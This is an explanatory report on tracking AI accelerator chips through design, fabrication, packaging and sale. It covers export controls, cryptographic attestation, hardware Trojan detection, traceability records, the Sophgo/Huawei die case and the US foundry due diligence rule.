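# Tracking semiconductor chips from design to data centre: provenance records and tamper-resistant attestation

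## What must be known about a chip, and who handles it on the way?

A semiconductor chip is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of silicon. Its provenance is the record of who designed it, who made it, and what they did to it. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held it. An attestation is a signed statement about a chip. A firm can sign one on paper (company attestation), or the chip can sign one with its own secret key (remote attestation). Electronics makers want this kind of evidence to protect against counterfeit parts. Governments want it too, largely because of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run large AI systems, and officials can't enforce the restriction without some idea of where the chips went.

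### Why AI policy looks to chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, or accelerators, in large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that four properties make this hardware easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are detectable, since 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely once they are public. Chips are also quantifiable. In 2020, OpenAI researchers quoted in an Asterisk essay noted that a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second, and that making it requires physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". Finally, few firms can make these chips. The AI research group Epoch AI estimates that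 the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, and that four designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the specialised memory and packaging capacity for such chips in 2025.

The argument has limits, some of which the 2024 paper lists. An operator can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and developers may learn to train models across many scattered sites with weaker chips. Having few makers also helps less once the chips have left the factory. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, put NVIDIA's 2024 H100 shipments at 1.5 to 2 million, but a count taken at the factory doesn't show where those chips went next.

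An export control is a legal rule against sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or customers without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the system. The rules for AI chips have changed several times. According to NVIDIA's annual report (NVIDIA, 2026), the government restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia in August 2022, then extended the restrictions to more chips and countries in October 2023. It began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. In February 2026 it licensed small shipments of the H200 to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first pass an inspection in the United States.

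Whether a sale needs a licence depends on technical measures, such as processing performance and memory bandwidth, and on the buyer. Since October 2023 the rules have covered companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even when the delivery address is elsewhere. An enforcement officer therefore has to establish the chip's model, its location and who controls the company that holds it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes far-reaching controls as hard to enforce and proposes building governance functions into the chips. It adds that these functions would still need to be backed by ownership tracking and some inspections.

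### One accelerator, many hands

A designer such as NVIDIA or AMD decides what an accelerator should do, writes an abstract model of its logic, and fills in parts of the model with ready-made blocks (IP cores) licensed from other companies. Design software, also from outside vendors, turns the model into a physical layout. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, this work takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip. The designer then sends the layout, typically as a GDSII file, to a foundry, a company that fabricates chips for other firms. US designers usually send the layout abroad. According to industry figures in Evertiq (2025), the United States has 51% of global chip design and 68% of design software and licensed blocks, but 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging.

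The foundry or a specialist mask maker uses the layout to produce photomasks, plates that work roughly like stencils. Light passes through them onto silicon wafers, typically 300 millimetres across, and hundreds of steps of depositing, etching and polishing build up circuits over the whole wafer at once. The foundry hands on a wafer that carries many copies of the same die, the piece of silicon for one chip. The accelerators are not yet separate objects at this stage, which matters for anyone who wants to number each one.

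Testing and packaging come next. Machines probe the dies, usually before a saw cuts the wafer apart, and only dies that pass go on to packaging. The foundry or an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT) then packages them. Most AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that comes through a separate supply chain and sits beside the logic die in the same package. TSMC packages the H100's processor alongside six such stacks. The finished chip therefore has several makers, and even a perfect record of the logic die's history would not cover the memory. Epoch AI models fabrication of the logic die as happening roughly 16 weeks before shipment and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, so the parts spend months at other firms before anyone sells a product.

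The packaging firm tests the chip a final time at extreme temperatures and voltages, then sends it to a contract manufacturer, which mounts it on a board and builds the boards into servers or whole racks. NVIDIA says it gets wafers from TSMC and Samsung, and memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. It lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the firms that assemble, test and package its final products.

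Chips are harder to track after assembly. NVIDIA's direct customers include server makers, system integrators and distributors, which sell on to cloud companies, other enterprises or further resellers. Each seller provides an invoice and shipping papers, but NVIDIA's own invoice often doesn't name the user. Even NVIDIA's figure for end customers is an estimate. In *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report, the company attributes 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers to end customers in the United States and Europe.

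A data-centre operator installs the machines at the end of the chain. The operator may then rent out computing time to customers, whom a custody record would not list because they never hold the chip. Repairs, replacements, resale and scrapping come later. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a paper on microcontrollers, warns that provenance can be harder to establish during maintenance than in first production. The same seems likely for accelerators resold second-hand, since the seller may have no relationship with the original maker.

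### Four claims, and how each fails

Someone who asks for a chip's provenance may be asking about any of four claims. Identity means that this is the chip with a given serial number. Integrity means that it matches its design, with nothing added or changed. Custody means that the named parties, and no others, have held it. Location means that it is now in a stated place.

The claims are largely independent. A smuggled H100 can be in the wrong country and still be genuine and unaltered, with its original serial number. A chip that contains a malicious circuit can have accurate papers and be in the building named on its licence.

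Research on counterfeit parts describes most of the standard failures. *Quantifiable Assurance* (Ahmed, Bepary and colleagues, 2022) defines recycling, remarking and cloning, and *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a foundry can overproduce. The last two rows of the table concern export enforcement.

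| Failure | What happens | Claim that breaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned chip | Someone copies the design and sells the copy as the original | Identity |
| Overproduced chip | The foundry makes more than the customer ordered and sells the extras | Custody |
| Remarked chip | Someone changes the printed markings so that the chip passes for another grade or model | Identity |
| Recycled chip | Someone pulls a used chip from old equipment and sells it as new | Custody |
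| Altered chip | Someone changes the circuit, in the layout file or during manufacture | Integrity |
| Front company | The real customer orders through a firm that hides its name | Custody |
| Diversion after sale | The holder moves the chip to a place or user that the export authorisation does not allow | Location |

Laboratory tests on the chip catch some of these better than others. The method in *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) identifies cloned, remarked and recycled memory chips by their electrical behaviour. According to the paper, it might miss overproduced chips and chips with forged papers, because the same firms usually designed and made them in the same way as legitimate chips. Laboratory tests are even less able to detect the problems in the last two rows of the table, since a diverted accelerator has no physical defect.

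Counterfeiting and diversion also differ in who commits the fraud. The buyer of a counterfeit is a victim and will gladly run checks. Much of the research assumes this. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (Valapu, Saha and colleagues, 2024), for example, treats end users and the firms that build systems as trusted parties and looks for dishonesty among distributors and other sellers. In diversion, the end user may have arranged the fraud, so a scheme that works well against counterfeits can become much less effective.

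### How a signed record works

Nearly every tracking scheme relies on a few cryptographic tools, which one example can introduce. Suppose a foundry sends a die to a packaging firm and writes the record "Die 4471, layout revision B, shipped to firm P on 3 March." Months later, a buyer receives a chip with a copy of this record and wants to know whether the foundry wrote it.

The foundry first computes a hash of the record. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of the record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash. A firm can also publish a hash in place of data it would rather keep private. Valapu and colleagues propose storing only the hash of each chip's ID in a shared ledger, so that outsiders can't read the ID.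 This works if the IDs are long and random. If they were nine-digit serial numbers, an outsider could hash all billion possibilities within minutes and look for matches.

Next the foundry signs the hash. It holds a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers, of which it keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). Writing m for the record and H(m) for its hash, the foundry computes

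s = Sign(private key, H(m))

and attaches s, the digital signature, to the record. The buyer hashes the copy that arrived and runs

Verify(public key, H(m), s),

which returns "valid" only if the holder of the matching private key signed exactly this record. If a dealer has changed 4471 to 4472 along the way, the hash differs and the check fails. The dealer can't make a new signature without the private key.

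The buyer still has to know that the public key belongs to the foundry and not the dealer. The buyer can check this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a party the buyer already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. A second certificate may do the same for the signer's own key, and so on, but the chain has to end at a key the buyer accepts without further proof.

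A signature stays valid however old it gets, so an old answer can be passed off as a current one. If a buyer asks the foundry's server whether anyone has reported die 4471 stolen, a dishonest dealer who controls the buyer's connection could replay a signed "no" from before the theft. To prevent this, the buyer includes a nonce (a random number used only once) in the question, and the server must sign its answer together with that number. The buyer rejects any answer that carries a different nonce.

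### The record and the object

If every check passes, the buyer knows that the foundry signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The central difficulty in tracking chips is that these checks can't show whether the record was true or whether the chip on the table is die 4471.

Provenance records can be false or incomplete even when every signature verifies. A foundry that makes 1,100 dies against an order for 1,000 can sign 1,000 honest records and leave out the other 100. Valapu and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their own ledger may falsify or omit transactions. Their scheme requires the recipient to confirm each delivery before ownership passes, which helps against theft in transit because the recipient won't confirm a delivery that never arrived. It helps much less when the seller and buyer have agreed on a false entry, as they can when the buyer is a front company.

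A record can be accurate and still accompany the wrong chip, because digital files can be copied perfectly. A fraudster who owns one genuine chip can print its serial number on ten others and give each of the ten buyers a copy of the authentic signed record. Each buyer's check will succeed, and the buyers will discover the fraud only if two of them compare serial numbers or report them to a common database.

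To make this harder, Valapu and colleagues have the recipient read an ID electronically from inside the chip and look up its hash, rather than trust the printed label. The check then depends on whether someone can copy the internal ID. Raj and colleagues point out that a malicious testing facility, which handles the chip before the first customer does, may reverse-engineer it to steal its ID and cryptographic secrets.

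A signed record can also be wrong about a chip's integrity. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) describes how a compromised foundry, a rogue engineer or someone who intercepts the layout file in transit can swap or alter cells of the circuit in ways that are difficult to detect after fabrication. The foundry's managers might then sign, in good faith, a false statement that die 4471 came from revision B. Because the signature would be valid, a buyer could discover the error only by examining the silicon.

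## Can anyone confirm that a finished chip matches its design?

Comparing a chip with its design requires a settled record of that design. Establishing one is difficult because the design takes several forms before it reaches the foundry. Synthesis software converts the designer's abstract description of the logic into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the connections between them. Other programs then place the gates, route the wires and check the timing to produce the layout file. Each program rewrites the design, so a good provenance record has to cover the programs as well as the files.

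### Keeping a record of the design

In a carefully run project, the vendor of a licensed block signs it, and the designer verifies the signature before using it. Engineers sign their changes, and a colleague has to approve them. A log records the version and settings of every tool, and hashes of its input and output files. Engineers also run equivalence checks, which test mathematically whether the netlist still does what the original description specified. Finally, named people sign off the layout and its hash, and the foundry recomputes the hash before making masks. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* recommends such controls as a baseline because they reduce the opportunities for tampering before anyone has to inspect a chip.

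Such a log shows which tools ran, but not whether anyone had tampered with them. Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, studied what an attacker could achieve through the design software alone. They ran ten open-source design tools on small but realistic jobs, recorded which files and programs each one touched, and traced the outside code it relied on. They then took known types of software attack and chip-design attack from earlier research and wrote rules for which could lead to which, at what design stage and with what result. Combining the rules gave 717 possible attack paths, of which they rated 60 as highly feasible, 346 as medium and 311 as low. The ratings reflect how much the tool measurements supported each path, so a low rating doesn't mean the attack would fail.

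A study of ten chip design tools found most of the weak points in borrowed code. Third parties wrote 62% of the shared libraries that Yosys, a popular synthesis tool, loads when it runs. Some libraries in the tools had gone more than a decade without an update. Eight of the ten tools could run outside scripts or call other programs. All 60 high-feasibility attack paths begin with a compromised toolchain or with someone exploiting a vulnerability or configuration setting.

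In the laboratory, the researchers used doctored libraries to make Yosys leak a design, lose its input file and read an altered one. The altered file put an invalid component into the netlist, which made later design stages fail. This sabotage falls well short of inserting a hidden backdoor, which would have to pass through those later stages unnoticed. Backdoors and similar malicious circuits make up 216 of the 717 paths but none of the 60 that the researchers rated highly feasible.

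Hashmat and colleagues matched the attacks to safeguards in a guide from the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. Requiring code changes to be signed and jointly approved makes it harder to insert malicious code into a tool's source. Reproducible builds let independent parties check that the same source compiles to identical programs. Other safeguards isolate the build machines, screen libraries for known flaws and trace each program to its origin. These safeguards help much less once someone has compromised a tool that already passed verification, or misuses a sound tool through a script. The study covers only open-source tools, whereas designers of leading chips rely heavily on commercial ones. Cadence, a major vendor, acknowledges open-source code in its products, so some of the weaknesses may carry over, but the study doesn't measure how many.

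### What the signed layout leaves open

A perfect provenance record can show that the foundry received exactly the file the designer signed, but the signature doesn't cover the chip made from that file. The foundry also has to change the file before making the masks, for example by adjusting shapes to compensate for the way light blurs them on the wafer. The mask data will therefore have a different hash from the signed layout even at an honest foundry.

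*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) uses the term "proof of fabrication" for the missing evidence that a physical chip matches its design. It lists correct manufacture among the things that users of today's secure processors have to assume. An attestation signed by the chip can't provide this evidence, because the foundry that made the chip also made the circuit that signs the attestation.

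The main worry is a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit. It might act as a kill switch or leak secrets, and it can lie dormant until a particular signal arrives. How well anyone can defend against Trojans depends on how much the attacker can change. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* concedes that no practical defence works against a foundry that can change anything about its process. It studies a narrower attack, in which the attacker swaps one standard cell (a small ready-made block such as a logic gate) for another from the same library.

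### Testing without opening the chip

Nearly every chip goes through an electrical test before it ships. A common method, the scan chain, links the chip's internal storage elements so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, run the logic for a step and read out the result. This finds manufacturing defects quickly but is much weaker against sabotage, because the tester can try only a tiny share of the possible patterns. For a Trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit value, trying every value at a billion per second would take about 580 years.

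The hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang describes a more basic difficulty in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on his blog, bunniestudios. The tester is relying on a circuit to report on itself, and extra logic could detect a scan and output the correct results until it ends. Buyers usually can't run the test anyway, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and often permanently disable the scan chain before sale.

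In side-channel comparison, a laboratory measures a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions while it runs, rather than checking its outputs, and compares the measurements with those from a trusted sample. The effect of a small Trojan is lost in the normal variation between chips. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the method can typically detect Trojans down to a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the size of the original design. The rule is old and rough, but for an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, even the ten-thousandth figure would mean that a Trojan of nearly 8 million transistors could go undetected. The comparison also depends on the sample being trustworthy, and if the masks were altered, every chip made from them has the change, including the sample.

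### Imaging against the layout

The most direct check is to photograph the circuit and compare it with the layout. *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations. The team couldn't insert Trojans into finished silicon, so Moos made ten small changes to each chip's design files. The others looked for mismatches without knowing where the changes were. They milled and etched each chip from the back to expose the layer that contains the cells, photographed it with a scanning electron microscope, and lined the pictures up with the layout. Software then compared each cell with a reference image of the same type of cell.

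| Chip generation | Area imaged | Microscope time | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 planted changes in total, the same figure given in *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's announcement of the work. There were 517 false alarms among the four chips' 3.4 million cells, few enough for people to check by hand. But all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip, where the team found only half of the replacements. Dust explains some of the false alarms, and a cleaner laboratory or a better microscope might have reduced the errors. The planted changes were random,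 whereas a real attacker would presumably choose replacements that look like the original.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* re-examines the same images to find out whether the misses came from poor pictures or from the cells themselves. Its method averages many pictures of each cell type to remove noise, then compares the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections visible in each cell. It caught every planted change, though with more false alarms than before on the 65 nm chip. All four cell libraries contained cells that have different functions but look almost identical, and three contained cells with exactly the same via pattern. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish those cells. As a demonstration, the researchers designed, but did not manufacture, a backdoor for a small open-source processor that uses only swaps between lookalike cells.

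Designers can find the lookalike cells in advance and avoid using them, with little overhead, at least on these chips. Leaving nine cell types out of the 28 nm design increased area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but the swap would show up because nothing in the design would resemble it. The study's prediction that lookalikes will become more common as features shrink is extrapolated from four libraries, none newer than 28 nm.

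An attacker can also alter a chip without changing any of its shapes, by changing the doping of a transistor (the impurities that control how it conducts). Ordinary electron-microscope images won't reveal this, but more sensitive, more expensive techniques can. *Two Countermeasures* cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which may expose such changes, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

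### Scaling up, and sampling

The chips in the 2023 study were tiny compared with the H100, whose main die measures 814 square millimetres. At the pace of the study's 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover that die once. This estimate is crude, since finer features would slow the work down and faster equipment would speed it up. It also counts only the cell layer, and a change to the wiring could be in a layer above. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), modern chips can have up to 100 layers. The report suggests saving time by stripping many copies of the chip to different depths and scanning them at once, or by scanning only critical parts such as a security module. Using many copies is expensive and destroys more chips, while scanning only critical parts leaves the rest of the die unexamined.

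Whichever option an inspector chooses, nobody can use the chips that have been examined. The inspector has to draw a sample and reason about the others. If a fraction p of the batch contains a Trojan, and imaging an altered chip reveals the change with probability q, then the chance of missing it in n randomly chosen chips from a large batch is

(1 − pq)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1% of the chips are altered and the imaging never fails. Ten samples would miss the problem 90% of the time, and it would take 299 to reduce that chance below 5%. However, a change to the masks affects every die printed from them, so one sample is enough if the imaging works. A foundry that wanted to alter only some of the chips would need a second set of masks, which costs millions of dollars. A larger sample doesn't help with the lookalike cells, because they look the same in every sample and q is therefore zero.

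Sampling can also fail if the foundry chooses the samples and supplies only chips that match the design, or if a dealer swaps the remaining chips after the inspection.

### Looking through the back of the chip

Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, proposed a way to check the actual chip someone will use. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent at infrared wavelengths of around 1,000 nanometres. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can therefore photograph the lowest circuit layers through the back of a chip, even after assembly onto a board, provided the back is exposed, as it is in several common types of package. High-energy X-rays can also image a chip in far more detail without destroying it, but they need a light source the size of a building and take about three hours to image 20 cubic microns.

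Infrared light is too coarse to show a chip's smallest features. Huang's later system can photograph a whole chip in minutes, and on a 130 nm chip it has a reasonable chance of counting the gates. On a 22 nm chip, it can only limit the possible extra circuitry to a couple of dozen storage elements. Huang therefore combines it with scan-chain tests. Logic that fakes the test results takes up space, and a sufficiently demanding test would require so much of it that it could be visible in the images.

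Huang designed the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip that owners can inspect in this way. Open Source For You's *Verifiable Silicon Debuts at Scale* reports that it has been described as the first production-qualified silicon built for non-destructive verification. In bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), Huang works out what inspecting the chip's memory can establish. Without an inspection, an attacker could hide several kilobytes of memory that neither software nor the chip's size would reveal. Inspection would expose a separate hidden block, and the number of blocks matches the published source code. Huang can't rule out a single extra row in an existing block if the attacker has privileged access at the foundry. That row could hold a copy of a cryptographic key, though the attacker would still need somewhere to put the logic that uses it.

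### Keeping information from the foundry

Some methods try to prevent tampering or copying by withholding information from the foundry. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that depend on a secret key loaded after fabrication. With the wrong key, the chip produces wrong outputs. The foundry has the complete layout but not the key, so in theory it can't sell working copies and will find it harder to understand the circuit well enough to plant a useful Trojan.

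Researchers have repeatedly broken published locking schemes. Ahmed and colleagues describe automated attacks that recover the key within hours if the attacker has the netlist and a working chip. A foundry can derive the netlist from the layout and buy a working chip once the product is on sale. According to *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026), designers then slowed these attacks by making wrong keys cause errors on only a few inputs, but the new circuits left recognisable traces in the netlist that other attacks could exploit.

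In tests reported in *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026), existing attacks broke four kinds of lock with little computing effort. Schemes built on established cryptography, including the paper's own, withstood the attacks. That is encouraging, but earlier schemes also seemed secure until someone found an attack that broke them. Outsiders also have trouble checking the schemes because most lack a reference implementation, as *LockForge* (2025) points out.

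Hardware metering applies a similar idea to each chip separately. Each chip leaves the foundry locked and with its own identity, and the designer has to issue the code that activates it. The foundry doesn't have these codes, so any extra chips it makes should be unusable. Raj and colleagues propose a closely related scheme in which a remote service stores chip identities and unlocking keys. Metering helps the designer control how many chips work, which is relevant to counting dies, but an activated chip could still contain a Trojan.

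In split manufacturing, one foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, and a second, more trusted plant adds the remaining wiring. The first foundry then can't be sure what the circuit does, though it may be able to guess, because layout software tends to put connected gates close together. The second plant must be able to finish the first one's wafers, which limits the choice of plants because so few companies make advanced chips.

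### Leading-edge AI chips

None of the imaging studies described here examined a leading-edge AI accelerator. The newest chip in the electron-microscope work used a 28 nm process, and Huang's infrared work concentrates on 22 nm and older, while NVIDIA's H100 uses a 4 nm-class process. Hashmat and colleagues cite a red-team exercise in which even optimised 7 nm layouts remained vulnerable to Trojans added at fabrication. NVIDIA and AMD don't appear to have publicly described using logic locking or split manufacturing for their accelerators.

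Electron microscopes can show the transistors in the latest chips, and commercial teardown firms already photograph them. The harder problems are the time it takes to image a large die and access to the layout, which is among a designer's most closely guarded files. NVIDIA could compare its chips with its own layouts, but a government would need NVIDIA's help, and a rival state would want to choose the samples itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors review the designs and check a few randomly selected chips against them.

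Checking a separate security chip seems more achievable than checking a whole accelerator. Huang expects infrared inspection to be most useful for these chips, which store keys and don't need the newest manufacturing process. An accelerator's board could include a security chip designed without lookalike cells and with its back polished for imaging. Inspectors could then have fairly strong evidence about whether that chip matches its design. They would know much less about the accelerator beside it, where a Trojan might feed the security chip false information to sign.

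## How are wafers, dies and packages counted and tied to a customer?

A chip that matches its design may still be undeclared or made for someone other than the customer named on the order. Foundries and packaging firms already keep detailed production records, mainly so that their engineers can find out why chips fail. These records can also help count the chips a factory has made, but they are much less useful for identifying the actual customer.

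### From wafer to package

Wafers move through a fabrication plant in lots, usually of up to 25. A laser marks each wafer with its own identifier, and the factory's software logs every machine that processes it. SEMI, an industry association for chip manufacturing, publishes standards that let machines from different vendors read the marks and exchange the data. SEMI T7 defines a small square code for the back of the wafer. SEMI E142 defines an electronic map that records each die's column, row and test result. SEMI T23 covers single-device traceability, which means keeping a history for each chip rather than each lot, and passing it along the supply chain.

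Suppose die 4471 from the earlier example sits in column 5, row 3 of wafer 12. A tester probes it and records a pass at that position on the map. A saw then cuts up the wafer while a sticky film underneath holds the dies in place. An assembly machine uses the map to pick up the die and sets it on a package base. Its software can log the move from wafer 12, column 5, row 3 to base 880. The base has its own code, and a laser marks the outside of the package at the end of the line. If all these entries exist, an engineer can trace the mark on a finished chip back to one spot on one wafer.

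The trail is most likely to break between die and package. A bare die usually has no visible serial number, so once it leaves the film, its identity depends on the machine's log. If the map is one column out of line with the wafer, the machine picks up the wrong die every time, and every entry for that wafer is false. A packaging firm may also combine dies from several wafers into one assembly lot and record only its own lot number, which someone then has to match with the foundry's. Many package marks show just a part number, a date and a lot code, which thousands of chips can share, and a counterfeiter can grind off a mark and print another. An electronic chip ID, a number written permanently into the die, solves several of these problems because the packaging firm can read it after assembly.

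### Sophgo's order

Even a complete record traces chips only to the customer named on the order, and in the largest known case that name seems to have been misleading.

The United States restricts sales to Huawei, a Chinese electronics company, of products that depend on American technology. The restriction covers chips made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan because the equipment there contains such technology. *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, from heise online, reports that TSMC has denied supplying Huawei after September 2020. But *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that in autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI accelerators, and found a TSMC die inside.

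The teardown identified the die's maker but couldn't show who had ordered it. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* cites unnamed people familiar with the US investigation, who said the die matched a chip that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, and BIS added Sophgo to its trade blacklist in January 2025. Sophgo denied any connection and said it had given TSMC evidence of this. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, heise online reports.

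Lennart Heim of the US think tank RAND estimated that TSMC made about 2.9 million dies to the design Sophgo ordered, and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number at more than 2 million, citing government officials. TSMC presumably knows the exact number but doesn't appear to have published it. Huawei's later 910C has two logic dies in each package, so 2 to 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1 to 1.45 million packages, before any losses in packaging. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025.

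In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation, since the regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. That would far exceed the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion to Huawei, according to Claims Journal. TSMC doesn't appear to have paid anything so far. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. Since Seagate's penalty is the highest, BIS can't have fined TSMC a billion dollars by mid-2026, and no fine seems to have been announced since.

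Perfect factory records would not have prevented any of this. Even if TSMC had logged every die by wafer and coordinates, and every shipment by serial number and destination, the records would have shown only that Sophgo ordered the dies and that TSMC sent them where Sophgo asked, not what Sophgo meant to do with them. With such records and a readable number on the die in the 910B, however, investigators could have tied the die to a particular order and shipping date, rather than relying on a match between designs.

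There were better clues in the order itself. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors, which made it difficult and expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known firm affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 cut-off, so it might have noticed a resemblance by comparing the two layouts, if its contracts allowed that. TSMC has since become more cautious. In 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a customer in Singapore, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible export violations.

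### The foundry due diligence rule

A few months after the teardown, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry due diligence rule. Earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS decided that this was too easy to get around, because some chips with fewer transistors are powerful enough to need a licence, and a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another firm package it into a product that exceeds the controls. Foundries often had to take the customer's word for a chip's performance, because contracts can prohibit them from analysing the design file, and the file can be hard to interpret.

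The 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It applies to logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, and to any logic chip with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export it must meet the licence requirements for controlled chips, unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

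- **The designer is approved or authorised.** BIS published a list of 33 approved designers that the government had vetted, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Other designers can be authorised for a limited time. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, must have no ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (which includes China), and must agree to supply information about themselves.
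- **The foundry packages the chip.** It must do so outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and attest that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- **An approved OSAT packages the chip.** BIS named 24 of these firms, and their attestation about the transistor limit counts in the same way.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Nobody has to count actual transistors. For each die, the firm multiplies the area A by the density d, the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, and then adds up the dies in the package:

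N = d₁A₁ + d₂A₂ + …

TSMC's N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's figures, so a die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 134 square millimetres, roughly a sixth of the area of the H100's main die. A foundry can apply this measure without trusting the customer, because it knows its own process and can measure the die.

Sophgo's order would have had trouble passing this test. Sophgo is a Chinese company, so it could be neither approved nor authorised. Epoch AI puts the 910C's logic dies at about 665 square millimetres each. TSMC's 7 nm process typically fits about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so if Sophgo's dies were the same size, each would have about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit.

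A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese parent would be harder to catch, because it could qualify on paper as an authorised designer. The rule therefore requires foundries to fill in a vetting form for each authorised designer. The form covers whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party to the deal is on a government screening list, whether anyone seems to be overpaying, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder. The foundry must treat an unresolved "yes" to any question as a warning sign and investigate it.

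Foundries also have to report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report includes the designer's name and address, the completed form and the total quantity sold of each chip model, but no serial numbers. The reports don't cover approved designers such as NVIDIA, so its accelerators don't appear in them.

### Objections and amendments

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the US chip industry's trade body, asked BIS to narrow the rule by exempting chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it said are unlikely to be useful for AI training. It also asked for exemptions for a foundry's own test chips and for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. A multi-project run typically yields a few hundred dies of each design. If BIS still wanted to control these runs, the association suggested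 a limit of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per end user in each run. That is far fewer than Sophgo's millions of dies, but the proposal doesn't limit the number of runs.

The association's objection about timing is harder to answer. When a designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers for packaging. The OSAT hasn't packaged anything by then, so it can only attest to a plan. The association proposed dropping this requirement when the foundry ships to an approved OSAT. The OSAT could then attest to the finished package, which it can examine, but the foundry would already have shipped the wafers.

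The association also asked BIS to leave dummy transistors out of the count. These perform no logic and only help the manufacturing steps work evenly across the die. The formula can't exclude them because it uses only density and area. Excluding them would give a fairer number, but the foundry would have to study the design or accept the customer's figure, and BIS chose the formula to avoid relying on customers.

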